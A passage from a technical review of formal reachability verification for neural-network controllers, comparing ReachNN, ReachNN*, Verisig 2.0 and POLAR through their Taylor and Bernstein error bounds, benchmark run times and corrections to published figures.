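As the cells shrink, this bound converges to the true error of the polynomial. In the example with L = 5 and a width of 0.1, a precision of δ = 0.001 requires 708 cells in each direction, or about 500,000 samples. With four inputs, the same precision requires 1,000 cells in each direction, or 10¹² samples.

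| Inputs | Samples, L = 5, δ = 0.01 | Samples, L = 5, δ = 0.001 | Samples, L = 50, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 501,264 | 50 million |
| 3 | 658,503 | 652 million | 650 billion |
| 4 | 100 million | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |

The tool has to repeat this at every control step, and each sample requires evaluating both the network and the polynomial once. The number of samples grows with the m-th power of L, so a loose Lipschitz constant greatly increases the run time. If L is 30 times too large, as in the two-layer example above, ReachNN takes 900 times as many samples as necessary with two inputs and 810,000 times as many with four.

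Most of this effort goes into proving that the polynomial is accurate rather than making it accurate. On a box 0.2 wide, Huang and colleagues measured an actual error of about 10⁻¹² for a ReLU controller and about 10⁻⁴ for sigmoid and tanh controllers of the same plant. The error bounds that ReachNN proved for these controllers were between 0.009 and 0.02, at least a hundred times larger. The bounds are loose because the allowance adds the possible change in the polynomial to the possible change in the network, as if one could rise while the other fell. A good approximation has nearly the same slope as the network, so the gap between them changes much more slowly than either function.

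The proof of the sampled bound seems to have a small gap, because it assumes that P has the same Lipschitz constant L as the network, which is true with one input but can fail with several. For example, the function √(x² + y²) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable on the unit square is roughly x + y − 0.59xy, which has a slope of √2 at the origin. With m inputs, the slope of P can exceed L by a factor of at most √m, so multiplying the allowance by (1 + √m)/2 would repair the proof. This would widen the allowance by 21 per cent with two inputs and by 50 per cent with four. The published results are probably unaffected, because the layer-by-layer product tends to overestimate L by more than this.

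### Results against intervals, Sherlock and Verisig

For controllers that mix activation functions, the only existing alternative to ReachNN was to bound the output range with intervals. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the plant dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁, with a controller that has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and uses both ReLU and tanh. They tried to prove that every trajectory from [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6] reaches the goal set [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3]. With interval bounds, the flowpipes blew up after 25 control steps. With ReachNN, they stayed narrow for all 35 steps, and the tool proved the property in 589 seconds.

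The main experiment covered 24 controllers, four for each of six plants. Sherlock could handle only the ReLU controllers, and Verisig only the sigmoid and tanh ones. The table gives the run time in seconds for each property that a tool proved.

| Plant | State variables | ReLU: ReachNN | ReLU: Sherlock | Sigmoid: ReachNN | Sigmoid: Verisig | Tanh: ReachNN | Tanh: Verisig | Mixed: ReachNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
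| 1 | 2 | 3,184 | 41 | 779 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 589 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 3 | 280 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 543 |
| 3 | 2 | 982 | 139 | 1,467 | 27 | 1,481 | 26 | unknown |
| 4 | 3 | 396 | 19 | 253 | 7 | 244 | 7 | 108 |
| 5 | 3 | 5,487 | 12 | no | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 6 (TORA) | 4 | 7,842 | 33 | no | 34 | no | 35 | 10,032 |

ReachNN proved 16 of the 24 properties. On the ReLU controllers, ReachNN and Sherlock always succeeded, but ReachNN took 7 to 457 times as long. On the sigmoid and tanh controllers, ReachNN and Verisig each proved 6 of 12 properties. Only ReachNN succeeded with the sigmoid controllers of plants 1 and 2, where Verisig's flowpipes blew up after 22 and 7 steps, and only Verisig succeeded on TORA. Where both succeeded, ReachNN took 35 to 57 times as long. The mixed controllers are the strongest argument for ReachNN, because it proved four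 of those six properties and neither Sherlock nor Verisig could attempt them.

The three "no" entries are most safely read as failures to prove the property, not as proofs that the system violates it. Huang and colleagues define "No(n)" to mean that the system has not reached the goal set at step n. On TORA, ReachNN reported No(7) and Verisig proved that the system reaches the goal set at step 10, so the two results are compatible. The "no" for plant 5 refers to step 10, the same step at which ReachNN proved the property for the ReLU controller. But in *Verisig 2.0* (2021), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues reused these benchmarks and reported that both their own tool and the improved ReachNN* proved the property for the sigmoid controller.

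Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to large approximation errors, and the long run times to the number of samples. TORA needs many samples because it has four inputs, although its initial box is only 0.02 to 0.03 wide. With L = 5 and δ = 0.001, even a box 0.02 wide needs 1.6 billion samples per control step. The run with the sigmoid controller took nine hours and ended without a proof.

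### Do Taylor models lack an error bound?

Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring Bernstein polynomials to Taylor models. They correctly noted that Taylor expansions cannot handle ReLU networks. They also claimed that there is "no theoretical upper bound estimation for Taylor models", which is wrong for smooth activation functions.

Taylor's theorem gives such a bound. If f has enough derivatives, the error of its degree-k expansion at c equals

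f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ) · (x − c)ᵏ⁺¹ / (k + 1)!

for some ξ between c and x. This is the Lagrange form of the remainder, and a tool can bound it by bounding the derivative over the interval. The degree-3 expansion of tanh at zero, x − x³/3, is also its degree-4 expansion, because the fourth-degree term is zero. The fifth derivative of tanh never exceeds 16 in absolute value. On [−0.5, 0.5] the error is therefore at most 16 · 0.5⁵/120, or 0.0042, and the actual maximum is 0.0038. For a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 on the same interval, the a priori bound is 0.29 and the actual error is about 0.011.

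Two years later, in POLAR, Huang and colleagues themselves used the Lagrange form to bound the Taylor remainders of individual neurons.

The remark is fairer when applied to whole networks, which ReachNN approximates. There the tool would have to bound a higher derivative of a composition of many layers, and in 2019 no practical method did this beyond the lowest orders. Entesari and Fazlyab now do so for smooth networks. They expand the network to second order around the centre of the input box and bound the error by M·r³/6, where r is the distance from the centre and M bounds how fast the second derivatives can change. They compute M layer by layer, much as ReachNN computes L. Halving the width of the box reduces this error bound by a factor of eight, but reduces ReachNN's a priori bound only by a factor of two.

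Xie and Alanwar prove that when the input set is wider than a certain threshold, Taylor expansions of every degree give bounds that are valid but too large to use, because the expansion converges only within a limited distance of its centre. Bernstein polynomials converge on input sets of any finite width.

### Retraining the controller

Since the Lipschitz constant strongly affects the result, another option is to retrain the controller to have a smaller one. Huang and colleagues tried this on a pendulum balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables. The original ReLU controller had a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5, and the error bound became too large by the tenth of 25 control steps. They trained a new network to reproduce the original's outputs, with a penalty on the product of the layers' norms, and its constant was 14.7. In simulation, the new network stabilised the pendulum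 about as well as the original, and its reachable sets were much tighter.

The weight of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, L stays large, and if it is too large, the new network no longer imitates the old one. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed weight with a rule for combining two gradients, one that reduces the imitation error and one that moves L towards a target value.

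- If the two gradients broadly agree, the update follows the direction halfway between them, which should improve both quantities.
- If they conflict, the update uses only the part of the imitation gradient that is perpendicular to the other one, so the imitation error falls and L stays roughly constant.
- If they conflict but the imitation error is already within tolerance, the roles are reversed, and L falls while the imitation error stays roughly constant.

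The method, called verification-aware distillation, queries the old controller for its output at sampled states. It therefore doesn't need the original training data, and it works no matter how that controller was trained.

Fan and colleagues first measured the effect of L by training several controllers to imitate the same optimal controller for plant 1. With L = 9.34, ReachNN proved the property in 1,063 seconds. With L = 100 it ran for 6,668 seconds without a proof, and with L = 390 it completed only five steps in 13 hours. Verisig does not use L explicitly, but it also failed sooner as L rose, after 22, 14 and 5 steps at L = 11.3, 100 and 400. Sherlock took 6 seconds for each of three ReLU controllers with L from 8.3 to 93.6, and its reachable sets hardly changed. This suggests that the other two tools' sets grew because of how those tools bound the error, not because of how the controllers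 behaved, although Sherlock was not tested on networks with L as high as 390.

The main case study was a simplified car that had to steer around obstacles to reach a target. The original controller had a Lipschitz constant of 244.3. All simulated trajectories reached the target safely, but ReachNN ran for 13 hours and computed a reachable set that intersected an obstacle at step 15.

| Lipschitz constant | Outcome | Time (s) |
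|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (original) | unknown after 15 steps | about 47,000 |
| 100.0 | unknown after 34 steps | 13,765 |
| 13.1 | proved at step 40 | 4,657 |

On tanh controllers for the same car, distillation lowered the constant from 348.6 to 17.1, which let Verisig analyze 18 steps instead of 6, still short of the required 40.

The proof for L = 13.1 applies only to the retrained controller and does not establish whether the original was safe. The retrained car also turns more slowly than the original and passes closer to the obstacle. Retraining is acceptable if the developer is free to deploy the new network, and Fan and colleagues present the method as part of the design process, but it does not help someone who has to certify a controller that is already fixed. A low Lipschitz constant also limits how sharply a controller can react, so some tasks may require a higher one.

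Later work has moved verification further into training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) searches directly for a controller whose closed loop reaches its target and avoids the obstacles. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds the limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network's architecture, so training needs no penalty on that constant. In its tests on randomly initialised networks, bounds on the second derivatives grew much more slowly than for ordinary networks.

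### ReachNN*

Huang and colleagues combined distillation with faster sampling in ReachNN*, released in 2020. The samples are independent and each requires the same computation, which suits a graphics processor. The method and its error bound stayed the same. On a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, ReachNN* was between 7 and 422 times as fast as the original ReachNN.

The two largest speed-ups in that range, 422 and 334, are less impressive because they were on the sigmoid and tanh controllers of TORA, where both versions ended with "no". Among the properties that ReachNN* proved without retraining, the largest speed-up was on the ReLU controller of plant 1, where the run time fell from 3,184 seconds to 26. On the two TORA controllers for which it found a proof, the run time fell by a factor of only about 7, from 7,842 to 1,126 seconds and from 10,032 to 1,410.

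Distillation is optional, and the user can specify a target for the Lipschitz constant. In one example, Huang and colleagues added an obstacle to the task for plant 1 with the mixed controller. ReachNN* returned "unknown" after 12,718 seconds with the original controller, but proved the property in 103 seconds with the distilled one. Distillation also allowed ReachNN* to prove the properties for the tanh controllers of plants 1 and 2, where it had previously returned "unknown".

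The verification times after distillation exclude retraining, which took 245 seconds on average. For the ReLU controller of TORA, verification fell from 1,126 seconds to 12, so the total with retraining is still about a quarter of the original time. For the mixed TORA controller, verification fell from 1,410 seconds to 674, a saving of about a third once retraining is included. On plants where verification already takes about a minute, retraining is worthwhile only if the first attempt fails.

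Even with the graphics processor, ReachNN* was slow or failed above three dimensions in tests by other groups. Ivanov and colleagues ran it on the twelve sigmoid and tanh controllers from the original experiment, and it proved nine of the properties. Each proof took between 20 and 130 seconds for systems with two or three state variables. On TORA, which has four, the proofs took 2,524 and 13,402 seconds, compared with 43 and 50 seconds for Verisig 2.0 on 40 processor cores. ReachNN* crashed on an adaptive cruise controller with a five-dimensional input.

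Two other papers report even larger speed-ups over ReachNN*. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) introduces DeepNNC, which also relies on Lipschitz constants, and reports that it is 768 times as fast. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) reports that BBReach on a single core was up to 2,500 times as fast as ReachNN* on 32 cores. BBReach is designed for controllers trained with verification in mind, so part of that advantage probably comes from the training.

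## Verisig 2.0: Taylor models passed through the network layer by layer

Verisig 2.0 works from the formula of the activation function and goes through the network one layer at a time, so, unlike Sherlock and ReachNN, it needs no samples. It is the third version of a method that began with differential equations.

### The first Verisig: a neuron as a differential equation

The sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ). In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) used this to turn each neuron into a dynamical system. For a neuron with input x, let g(t) = σ(t·x), where t is an artificial time unrelated to the plant's clock. The function g starts at 0.5, follows dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(x) at t = 1. A program that encloses the solutions of differential equations can therefore enclose the output of a neuron. The same method works for tanh, whose derivative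 is 1 − tanh².

The whole network becomes a hybrid system, one that switches between modes with different differential equations. Each layer is one mode. When t reaches 1, the system applies the next layer's weights and biases, resets t to zero and enters the next mode. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and about 2N state variables. Flow* can then analyse the network and the plant as one system, using Taylor models that preserve how the control input depends on the state.

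This is slow because Flow* must integrate over a full unit of artificial time for every layer, at every control step, to obtain a function whose formula is already known. A layer of 200 neurons requires it to track about 400 variables. Flow* is also a general-purpose tool and does not use the sigmoid's special properties.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the opposite one. The controller had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They split the starting positions into 13 intervals, and Verisig proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with the required score. The proofs took 8 to 24 minutes each and three hours in total. The proof failed on the remaining interval, where the team then found a starting position from which the car actually misses the required score.

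They reported no large approximation errors in their own experiments, but in the ReachNN tests, Verisig's flowpipes blew up on two of the plants.

### Replacing the integration with a Taylor series

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues dropped the artificial time in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021). Verisig 2.0 expands each neuron's activation function in a Taylor series around the midpoint of its input range, to a chosen degree k. It bounds the error with the Lagrange remainder, using the largest value of the (k + 1)th derivative on that range, then composes the result with the incoming Taylor model before moving to the next layer.

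The expansion itself takes little time. The derivatives of the sigmoid and tanh have known coefficients, which the tool can store in a table. It bounds a derivative on an interval by checking the endpoints and any local maxima and minima between them.

Consider a neuron whose input range is centred on 0. The degree-3 expansion of the sigmoid is

0.5 + x/4 − x³/48.

As with tanh, the x⁴ term is zero, so the fifth derivative gives a valid error bound. That derivative never exceeds 1/4 in absolute value, so the error is at most (1/4)·|x|⁵/120, or |x|⁵/480.

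| Input range | Remainder bound | Actual largest error | Width of the sigmoid's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | ±0.000065 | 0.000063 | 0.24 |
| [−1, 1] | ±0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.46 |
| [−2, 2] | ±0.067 | 0.047 | 0.76 |
| [−4, 4] | ±2.1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Making the input range four times as wide multiplies the bound by 4⁵, or 1,024. On [−0.5, 0.5] the remainder is about 0.05 per cent as wide as the sigmoid's range, and on [−2, 2] about 17 per cent. On [−4, 4] the remainder is more than four times as wide as the sigmoid's range, so the interval from 0 to 1 would be a better enclosure. A higher-degree polynomial would not help there, because the series converges only for |x| below π.

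A tool that applies the general formula for degree 3 uses the fourth derivative and gets slightly larger bounds, 0.00027 on [−0.5, 0.5] and 0.085 on [−2, 2]. It must use the fourth derivative when the range is not centred on 0, because the x⁴ term is then usually nonzero.

The error bound must hold on the whole range of the incoming Taylor model, including its remainder. In *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005) substituted a Taylor model of cos x, which reaches 1, into a Taylor model of eˣ that is valid only for arguments up to 0.69. At x = 0 the result was an interval from 2.339 to 2.662, which does not contain the true value, 2.718. Because the range includes the remainder, a growing remainder widens the next neuron's input range and so increases that neuron's Taylor error.

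Verisig 2.0 proved the same properties as the first Verisig in much less time. On Mountain Car, most intervals took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. On the adaptive cruise controller, each part of the initial set took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The gain was smaller on a quadrotor benchmark, where the plant takes up more of the computation. The remainders were also smaller, so in this case the increase in speed did not reduce accuracy.

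Ivanov and colleagues also compared the Taylor method with a mixed-integer program like Sherlock's, which used about 100 linear pieces for each sigmoid. The two methods took similar times on small networks. On the cruise controller's network, most of the mixed-integer runs took over an hour, some hit the 24-hour limit, and those that finished had errors about ten times as large as the Taylor method's.

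### Why ReLU is excluded

The ReLU's missing derivative at zero matters only when a neuron's input range contains zero, since the function is linear on either side. On [−1, 3], for example, the Taylor expansion around the midpoint 1 is x, which is wrong by 1 at −1. The second and higher derivatives at the midpoint are zero, so raising the degree changes neither the polynomial nor the error.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, x·σ(x), but leave this to future work. Swish differs from the ReLU by up to 0.28, and the tool would have to add that error to the remainder. The steeper version x·σ(100x) differs by at most 0.0028, but its fourth derivative is up to a million times as large, so a degree-3 expansion would be accurate only on very narrow ranges.

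### Why remainders grow from layer to layer

Suppose each of 20 neurons in a layer passes on a remainder of ±r, and a neuron in the next layer weights them all by 0.5 or −0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores the signs, so the weighted sum has a remainder of ±10r. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which reduces this to about ±2.5r, and the neuron then adds its own Taylor error. Three such layers multiply the original remainder by almost 16. With tanh, whose slope can reach 1, the factor can be as high as 1,000.

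The nonlinear terms add more. For a degree-2 expansion around a, let (p, I) be the Taylor model of the neuron's input, B(p) an interval bound on p, and J the Lagrange remainder. The new remainder is

(σ′(a) − a·σ″(a))·I + σ″(a)·(B(p)·I + I²/2) + J.

In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov and colleagues identify B(p) as a major contributor to this growth. To slow it, they adapt two techniques from the literature on differential equations, preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Their printed formula omits the factor of one half that their expansion implies, which doubles the middle term.

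### Preconditioning

Preconditioning changes the coordinates in which the tool bounds the polynomials. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs s + 0.1t and s − 0.1t, with s and t between −1 and 1. The pair of inputs lies in a thin strip along the diagonal. The smallest upright box around the strip has sides of length 2.2 and about six times the strip's area. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, a box fits the strip exactly.

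To find a suitable rotation, the tool scales all variables to [−1, 1], so the linear terms usually dominate. It then factors the matrix M of linear terms into M = QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is triangular. In the example, the columns of Q point along and across the strip. The tool computes the Taylor models of the activation functions in terms of Q, with no incoming remainder. Finally, it substitutes R, the higher-order terms and the old remainder, which it has converted to the same coordinates.

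Ivanov and colleagues combine the two parts again after every layer. Keeping them separate would help less after the first layer, since most of the variation would be in the part that the tool does not rotate. However, rotating an error box and then rotating it back can enlarge it. In a worked example by Neher and colleagues, one side of the box grew from 0.00013 to 0.00025. Preconditioning therefore helps only if it tightens the bound on the polynomials by more than the rotation enlarges the error.

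### Shrink wrapping

Over a long run the remainder may become large despite preconditioning. Shrink wrapping then replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, so that later steps can treat the former error as part of the polynomial. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, gives a simple example of why a larger set can lead to a tighter result. Multiplying the Taylor model x + [−0.1, 0.1], with x in [−1, 1], by itself gives a range of [−0.21, 1.21], because the arithmetic treats the two remainders as unrelated. The polynomial 1.1x covers the same values without a remainder, and its square has the range [0, 1.21].

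With several variables, the standard method multiplies by the inverse of the linear part and then enlarges the polynomial until it covers the remainder. In a two-variable example by Neher and colleagues, absorbing a remainder of about 5 per cent of the linear terms required enlarging the polynomial by 11 per cent. The method breaks down when the linear part is nearly singular. Bünger found an error in Makino and Berz's original theorem and constructed cases in which the enlarged set fails to contain the old one. He proved a corrected version, which stretches the domain of the polynomial instead of its values.

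This error does not affect Verisig 2.0, which encloses the state in a box and assigns a new variable to each side. This cruder method is valid and needs no matrix inverse, but it discards every relationship between the state variables and would increase the area of the thin strip above sixfold. The tool therefore applies it only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the total range. Ivanov and colleagues report that the more elaborate method was no more precise in their initial experiments.

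More recently, Le and colleagues applied shrink wrapping to controllers that choose each action by gradient descent instead of with a trained network. They handle the plant and the descent steps separately, so each problem has fewer dimensions.

### Run times

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on 17 combinations of plant and controller. The baseline, listed as Verisig, already propagates Taylor models but has neither preconditioning nor shrink wrapping. The table shows ten of the combinations, with the plant numbers from the ReachNN experiments.

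| Benchmark | Activation, hidden layers × neurons | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores (s) | Verisig 2.0, 1 core (s) | Verisig (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown |
| Plant 3 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 36 | 47 | 98 |
| Plant 5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 |
| Plant 5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown |
| TORA | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown |
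| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 |
| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 |

Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of the 17 properties, and Verisig proved 11. NNV, a range method designed mainly for ReLU networks, proved none of the 13 it could attempt.

The paper's headline speed-up of 21 times comes from plant 5 and compares Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores with Verisig on one. With both tools on one core, the speed-up is 5.4 times. Verisig 2.0 can compute the Taylor models of all the neurons in a layer in parallel, so extra cores help most with wide layers. Even there, 40 cores were at most 3.8 times as fast as one, because the plant computation and parts of the network computation still run on a single core. For the racing car, whose plant is complicated, the extra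 cores gave a gain of only 7 per cent.

Ivanov and colleagues did not time preconditioning and shrink wrapping separately, so the single-core times are the best available guide to their effect on run time. On the small Mountain Car network, Verisig 2.0 took 52 seconds and Verisig took 33, so the extra work did not save time overall. On every other benchmark that both tools proved, Verisig 2.0 was at least as fast. Part of this gain may come from its new data structures.

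Greater accuracy can also save time. The racing car steers by 21 laser distance measurements, and if the computed set of positions is too large, one beam may hit either of two walls. The tool then has to follow both cases separately. Avoiding these extra cases may explain some of the 14-fold speedup on that benchmark, but the baseline's time is puzzling because the Taylor version in the earlier 2021 paper took less than an hour on the same car with a network of the same size.

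The racing car result covers a strip of starting positions only 5 millimetres wide. The full interval is 20 centimetres, or 40 such strips, and would take about 38 hours if each strip took as long as this one. On Mountain Car, the remainder grew significantly faster for larger networks. In POLAR, Huang and colleagues argue that composing Taylor models often causes overestimation even with both techniques, and they add symbolic remainders to reduce it. Verisig 2.0 also failed on a quadrotor with 12 states in later comparisons.

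## POLAR: choosing Taylor or Bernstein for each neuron

POLAR, which Huang and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2022, sends Taylor models through the network layer by layer, as Verisig 2.0 does. But while Verisig 2.0 always expands the activation function in a Taylor series, POLAR also tries a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron and keeps whichever gives the tighter result, so it can handle ReLU networks as well as smooth ones. It uses symbolic remainders to slow the growth of the remainder from layer to layer, where Verisig 2.0 uses preconditioning and shrink wrapping.

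### One layer, step by step

Like Verisig 2.0, POLAR first applies the layer's weights and biases to get a Taylor model (p, I) for each neuron's input, then finds an interval [a, b] that contains p + I. It then chooses a Taylor or Bernstein approximation of the activation function for each neuron.

1. It expands the activation function in a Taylor series around the middle of [a, b] and bounds the error with the Lagrange remainder.
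2. It computes the Bernstein polynomial of the same degree on [a, b] and bounds its error from samples.
3. It substitutes (p, I) into both polynomials and adds the error bound of each.
4. It keeps the result with the narrower remainder and passes it to the next layer.

POLAR can use different kinds of polynomial for neighbouring neurons because the next layer needs only a polynomial and a valid remainder. For a ReLU whose input range contains zero in its interior, POLAR uses the Bernstein polynomial because the Taylor expansion is not available. POLAR-Express later introduced a tighter error bound specific to ReLU.

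To choose between Taylor and Bernstein, the tool has to approximate each smooth activation function twice and carry out the composition in the third step twice. The composition takes more computation than the approximation, because p can have hundreds of terms and the activation polynomial has only a few.

### Bernstein polynomials in one variable

ReachNN's Bernstein polynomial has as many variables as the network has inputs. Each Bernstein polynomial in POLAR approximates a single activation function σ, so it has only one variable, and constructing it at degree k takes only k + 1 values of σ.

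The error bound is ReachNN's sampled bound with one input. POLAR divides [a, b] into m equal cells, compares the polynomial B with σ at the centre c of each cell, and sets the remainder to [−ε, ε] with

ε = max |B(c) − σ(c)| + L · (b − a)/m,

where the maximum runs over the m centres and L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on [a, b]. For the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, L is at most 1, and the gap in ReachNN's proof does not arise with a single input.

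Halving the second term doubles the number of samples for a function with one input, but ReachNN would need 4,096 times as many for a network with 12 inputs. A controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 192 activation functions, so even with 1,000 samples for each error bound, POLAR evaluates a one-line formula fewer than 200,000 times per control step. With 12 inputs, ReachNN would need 16.8 million evaluations of the whole network just to build its degree-3 polynomial.

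How the two kinds of polynomial compare depends on the width of the input range. The table shows degree-3 approximations of the sigmoid. The Taylor column again uses the fifth-derivative bound.

| Input range | Taylor remainder | Actual Bernstein error | Bernstein remainder, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | ±0.000065 | 0.00075 | ±0.0010 |
| [−1, 1] | ±0.0021 | 0.0055 | ±0.0060 |
| [−1.5, 1.5] | ±0.016 | 0.016 | ±0.017 |
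| [−2, 2] | ±0.067 | 0.031 | ±0.032 |
| [−4, 4] | ±2.1 | 0.11 | ±0.11 |

The Taylor remainder is about 15 times smaller than the Bernstein remainder on the narrowest input range and about 20 times larger on the widest. The two are roughly equal on [−1.5, 1.5]. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of sampled function values, so it stays between the smallest and largest of them. Its error therefore cannot exceed the width of the function's output range, which is less than 1 for the sigmoid, while the Taylor remainder has no such limit.

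Huang and colleagues give a different reason for preferring Bernstein polynomials, but it is mistaken. They say that a Bernstein polynomial of degree k equals the function at k + 1 points, while a Taylor expansion is only sure to equal it at one. Interpolating polynomials do match the function at k + 1 points, but a Bernstein polynomial usually matches it only at the two ends of the interval. On [−0.5, 0.5], for example, one of the four sample points is 1/6, where the sigmoid is 0.5416 and its degree-3 Bernstein polynomial is 0.5410. The mistake does not make POLAR unsound, because the error bound doesn't rely on this claim.

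### When the tighter approximation gives the looser result

POLAR composes both candidates before comparing their remainders, because the candidate with the smaller error before composition can give the larger remainder afterwards. Comparing them first and composing only the better one would take less computation. Huang and colleagues define the "accuracy preservation problem" as whether a Taylor model that encloses a function more tightly than another still does so after both receive the same imprecise input. They give an example in which it does not.

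In the example, the input of a sigmoid neuron is 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y in [−1, 1]. The two candidates are

- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−0.0000793, 0.000192];
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder [−0.000242, 0.000242].

The first polynomial is the Taylor expansion at zero, and the second has the coefficients of the Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3]. Before composition, the Taylor remainder is 44 per cent narrower than the Bernstein remainder. After composition, according to the paper, the Taylor remainder is [−0.0466, 0.0477] and the Bernstein remainder is [−0.0253, 0.0253], which is little more than half as wide.

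The Taylor figure is wrong. The remainder of the composition comes from the incoming interval [−0.1, 0.1] multiplied by the linear coefficient, the error from the cubic term, and the candidate's own remainder. For the cubic term, Taylor model multiplication at degree 3 gives (0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1])³ a remainder of about [−0.026, 0.019], which is then multiplied by the cubic coefficient.

| Contribution to the width of the remainder | Taylor | Bernstein |
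|---|---|---|
| Incoming interval through the linear term | 0.05000 | 0.04971 |
| Cubic term | 0.00094 | 0.00021 |
| Own remainder | 0.00027 | 0.00048 |
| Total | 0.0512 | 0.0504 |

The Taylor candidate's remainder is therefore about [−0.0255, 0.0257], and the Bernstein candidate's is about ±0.0252, close to the printed value. For the Taylor remainder to reach 0.047, the polynomial's cubic term would have to contribute about 0.022, but x stays within [−0.3, 0.3], where that term is at most 0.00056. Wang and colleagues reprint these figures in the POLAR-Express paper.

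After the correction, the Bernstein candidate is still better, but by 1.6 per cent instead of almost half. This holds however the tool bounds the cubic term, because the other two contributions already add up to 0.05027 for Taylor and 0.05019 for Bernstein. The incoming interval is hundreds of times as wide as either candidate's own remainder, so a small difference in slope matters more than a large difference in accuracy. Bernstein's lower slope reduces the width by 0.00029, while its less accurate fit adds 0.00021.

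The effect is larger on wide ranges. On [−2, 2], the degree-3 Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid has a linear coefficient of 0.25 and a cubic coefficient of −0.0208, while the Bernstein polynomial has 0.203 and −0.0032. Interval arithmetic adds the errors from the two terms even though their slopes have opposite signs. If the neuron's input covers the whole range, a small incoming error of ±r can produce an output error of up to about ±0.5r with the Taylor polynomial, compared with about ±0.24r with the Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial's own remainder is also smaller on this range.

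Comparing the two polynomials after composition accounts for how each one affects the incoming error, but only through the current layer. By the same reasoning as in the example, the polynomial with the narrower remainder after this layer may not be the better one after the next. Trying every combination is infeasible, because 192 neurons with two options each give 2¹⁹² combinations.

### Why not use Bernstein polynomials everywhere?

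An earlier version of POLAR, which Huang and colleagues described in a manuscript submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2022, used a Bernstein polynomial for every neuron. They argued that a Bernstein polynomial is always more accurate than a Taylor expansion of the same degree. The table above shows that this claim is false for narrow ranges.

Their example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each, and one output, analysed at degree 2. With Taylor expansions, the remainder reached the order of 10²³ in the first hidden layer. With Bernstein polynomials, the output had a remainder of ±0.132. The huge Taylor remainder probably comes from an implementation that bounds the sigmoid's third derivative with crude interval arithmetic, rather than from Taylor expansions themselves. That derivative never exceeds 1/8, and with this network's weights and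 input ranges, the Lagrange remainder in the first layer should stay below 20. But even a remainder of 1 would be useless for a function that only takes values between 0 and 1, so the Bernstein polynomial is clearly the better choice there.

The Bernstein-only version failed on one benchmark that its competitors could verify, the sigmoid controller of plant 2 from the ReachNN experiments. ReachNN* proved the property in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 7. Huang and colleagues traced the failure to truncation, which moves terms above the chosen degree into the remainder. Removing the last term of a Taylor expansion leaves the expansion of the next lower degree, which is still a sensible approximation. The coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial change with its degree, so removing a term can leave a poor approximation and a large remainder.

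The published version, which chooses between Taylor and Bernstein for each neuron, proved the property in 9 seconds. The choice may have increased the run time in other cases. For plant 5's sigmoid controller, which has three layers of 100 neurons, the time rose from 15 seconds to 76. But the time for the same plant's ReLU controller also rose, from 7 seconds to 13. ReLU neurons gain nothing from a second candidate, so something else must also have changed between the two versions.

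### Symbolic remainders between layers

Even with a good polynomial for every neuron, the remainder grows because each layer encloses the previous layer's errors in a box. POLAR avoids part of this growth by not computing the box.

Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the first layer, and let Q₁ be the diagonal matrix that holds the linear coefficient of each neuron's polynomial. If the layer receives a Taylor model with remainder I₁, its output is

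q₁ + J₁ + Q₁W₁·I₁.

The polynomial part is q₁. The interval vector J₁ holds the errors that arise in this layer, namely the remainders of the activation polynomials and the errors from their nonlinear terms. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic would now evaluate Q₁W₁·I₁ as a box and add it to J₁. POLAR instead stores the matrix Q₁W₁ together with the original interval I₁. After the second layer, the output is

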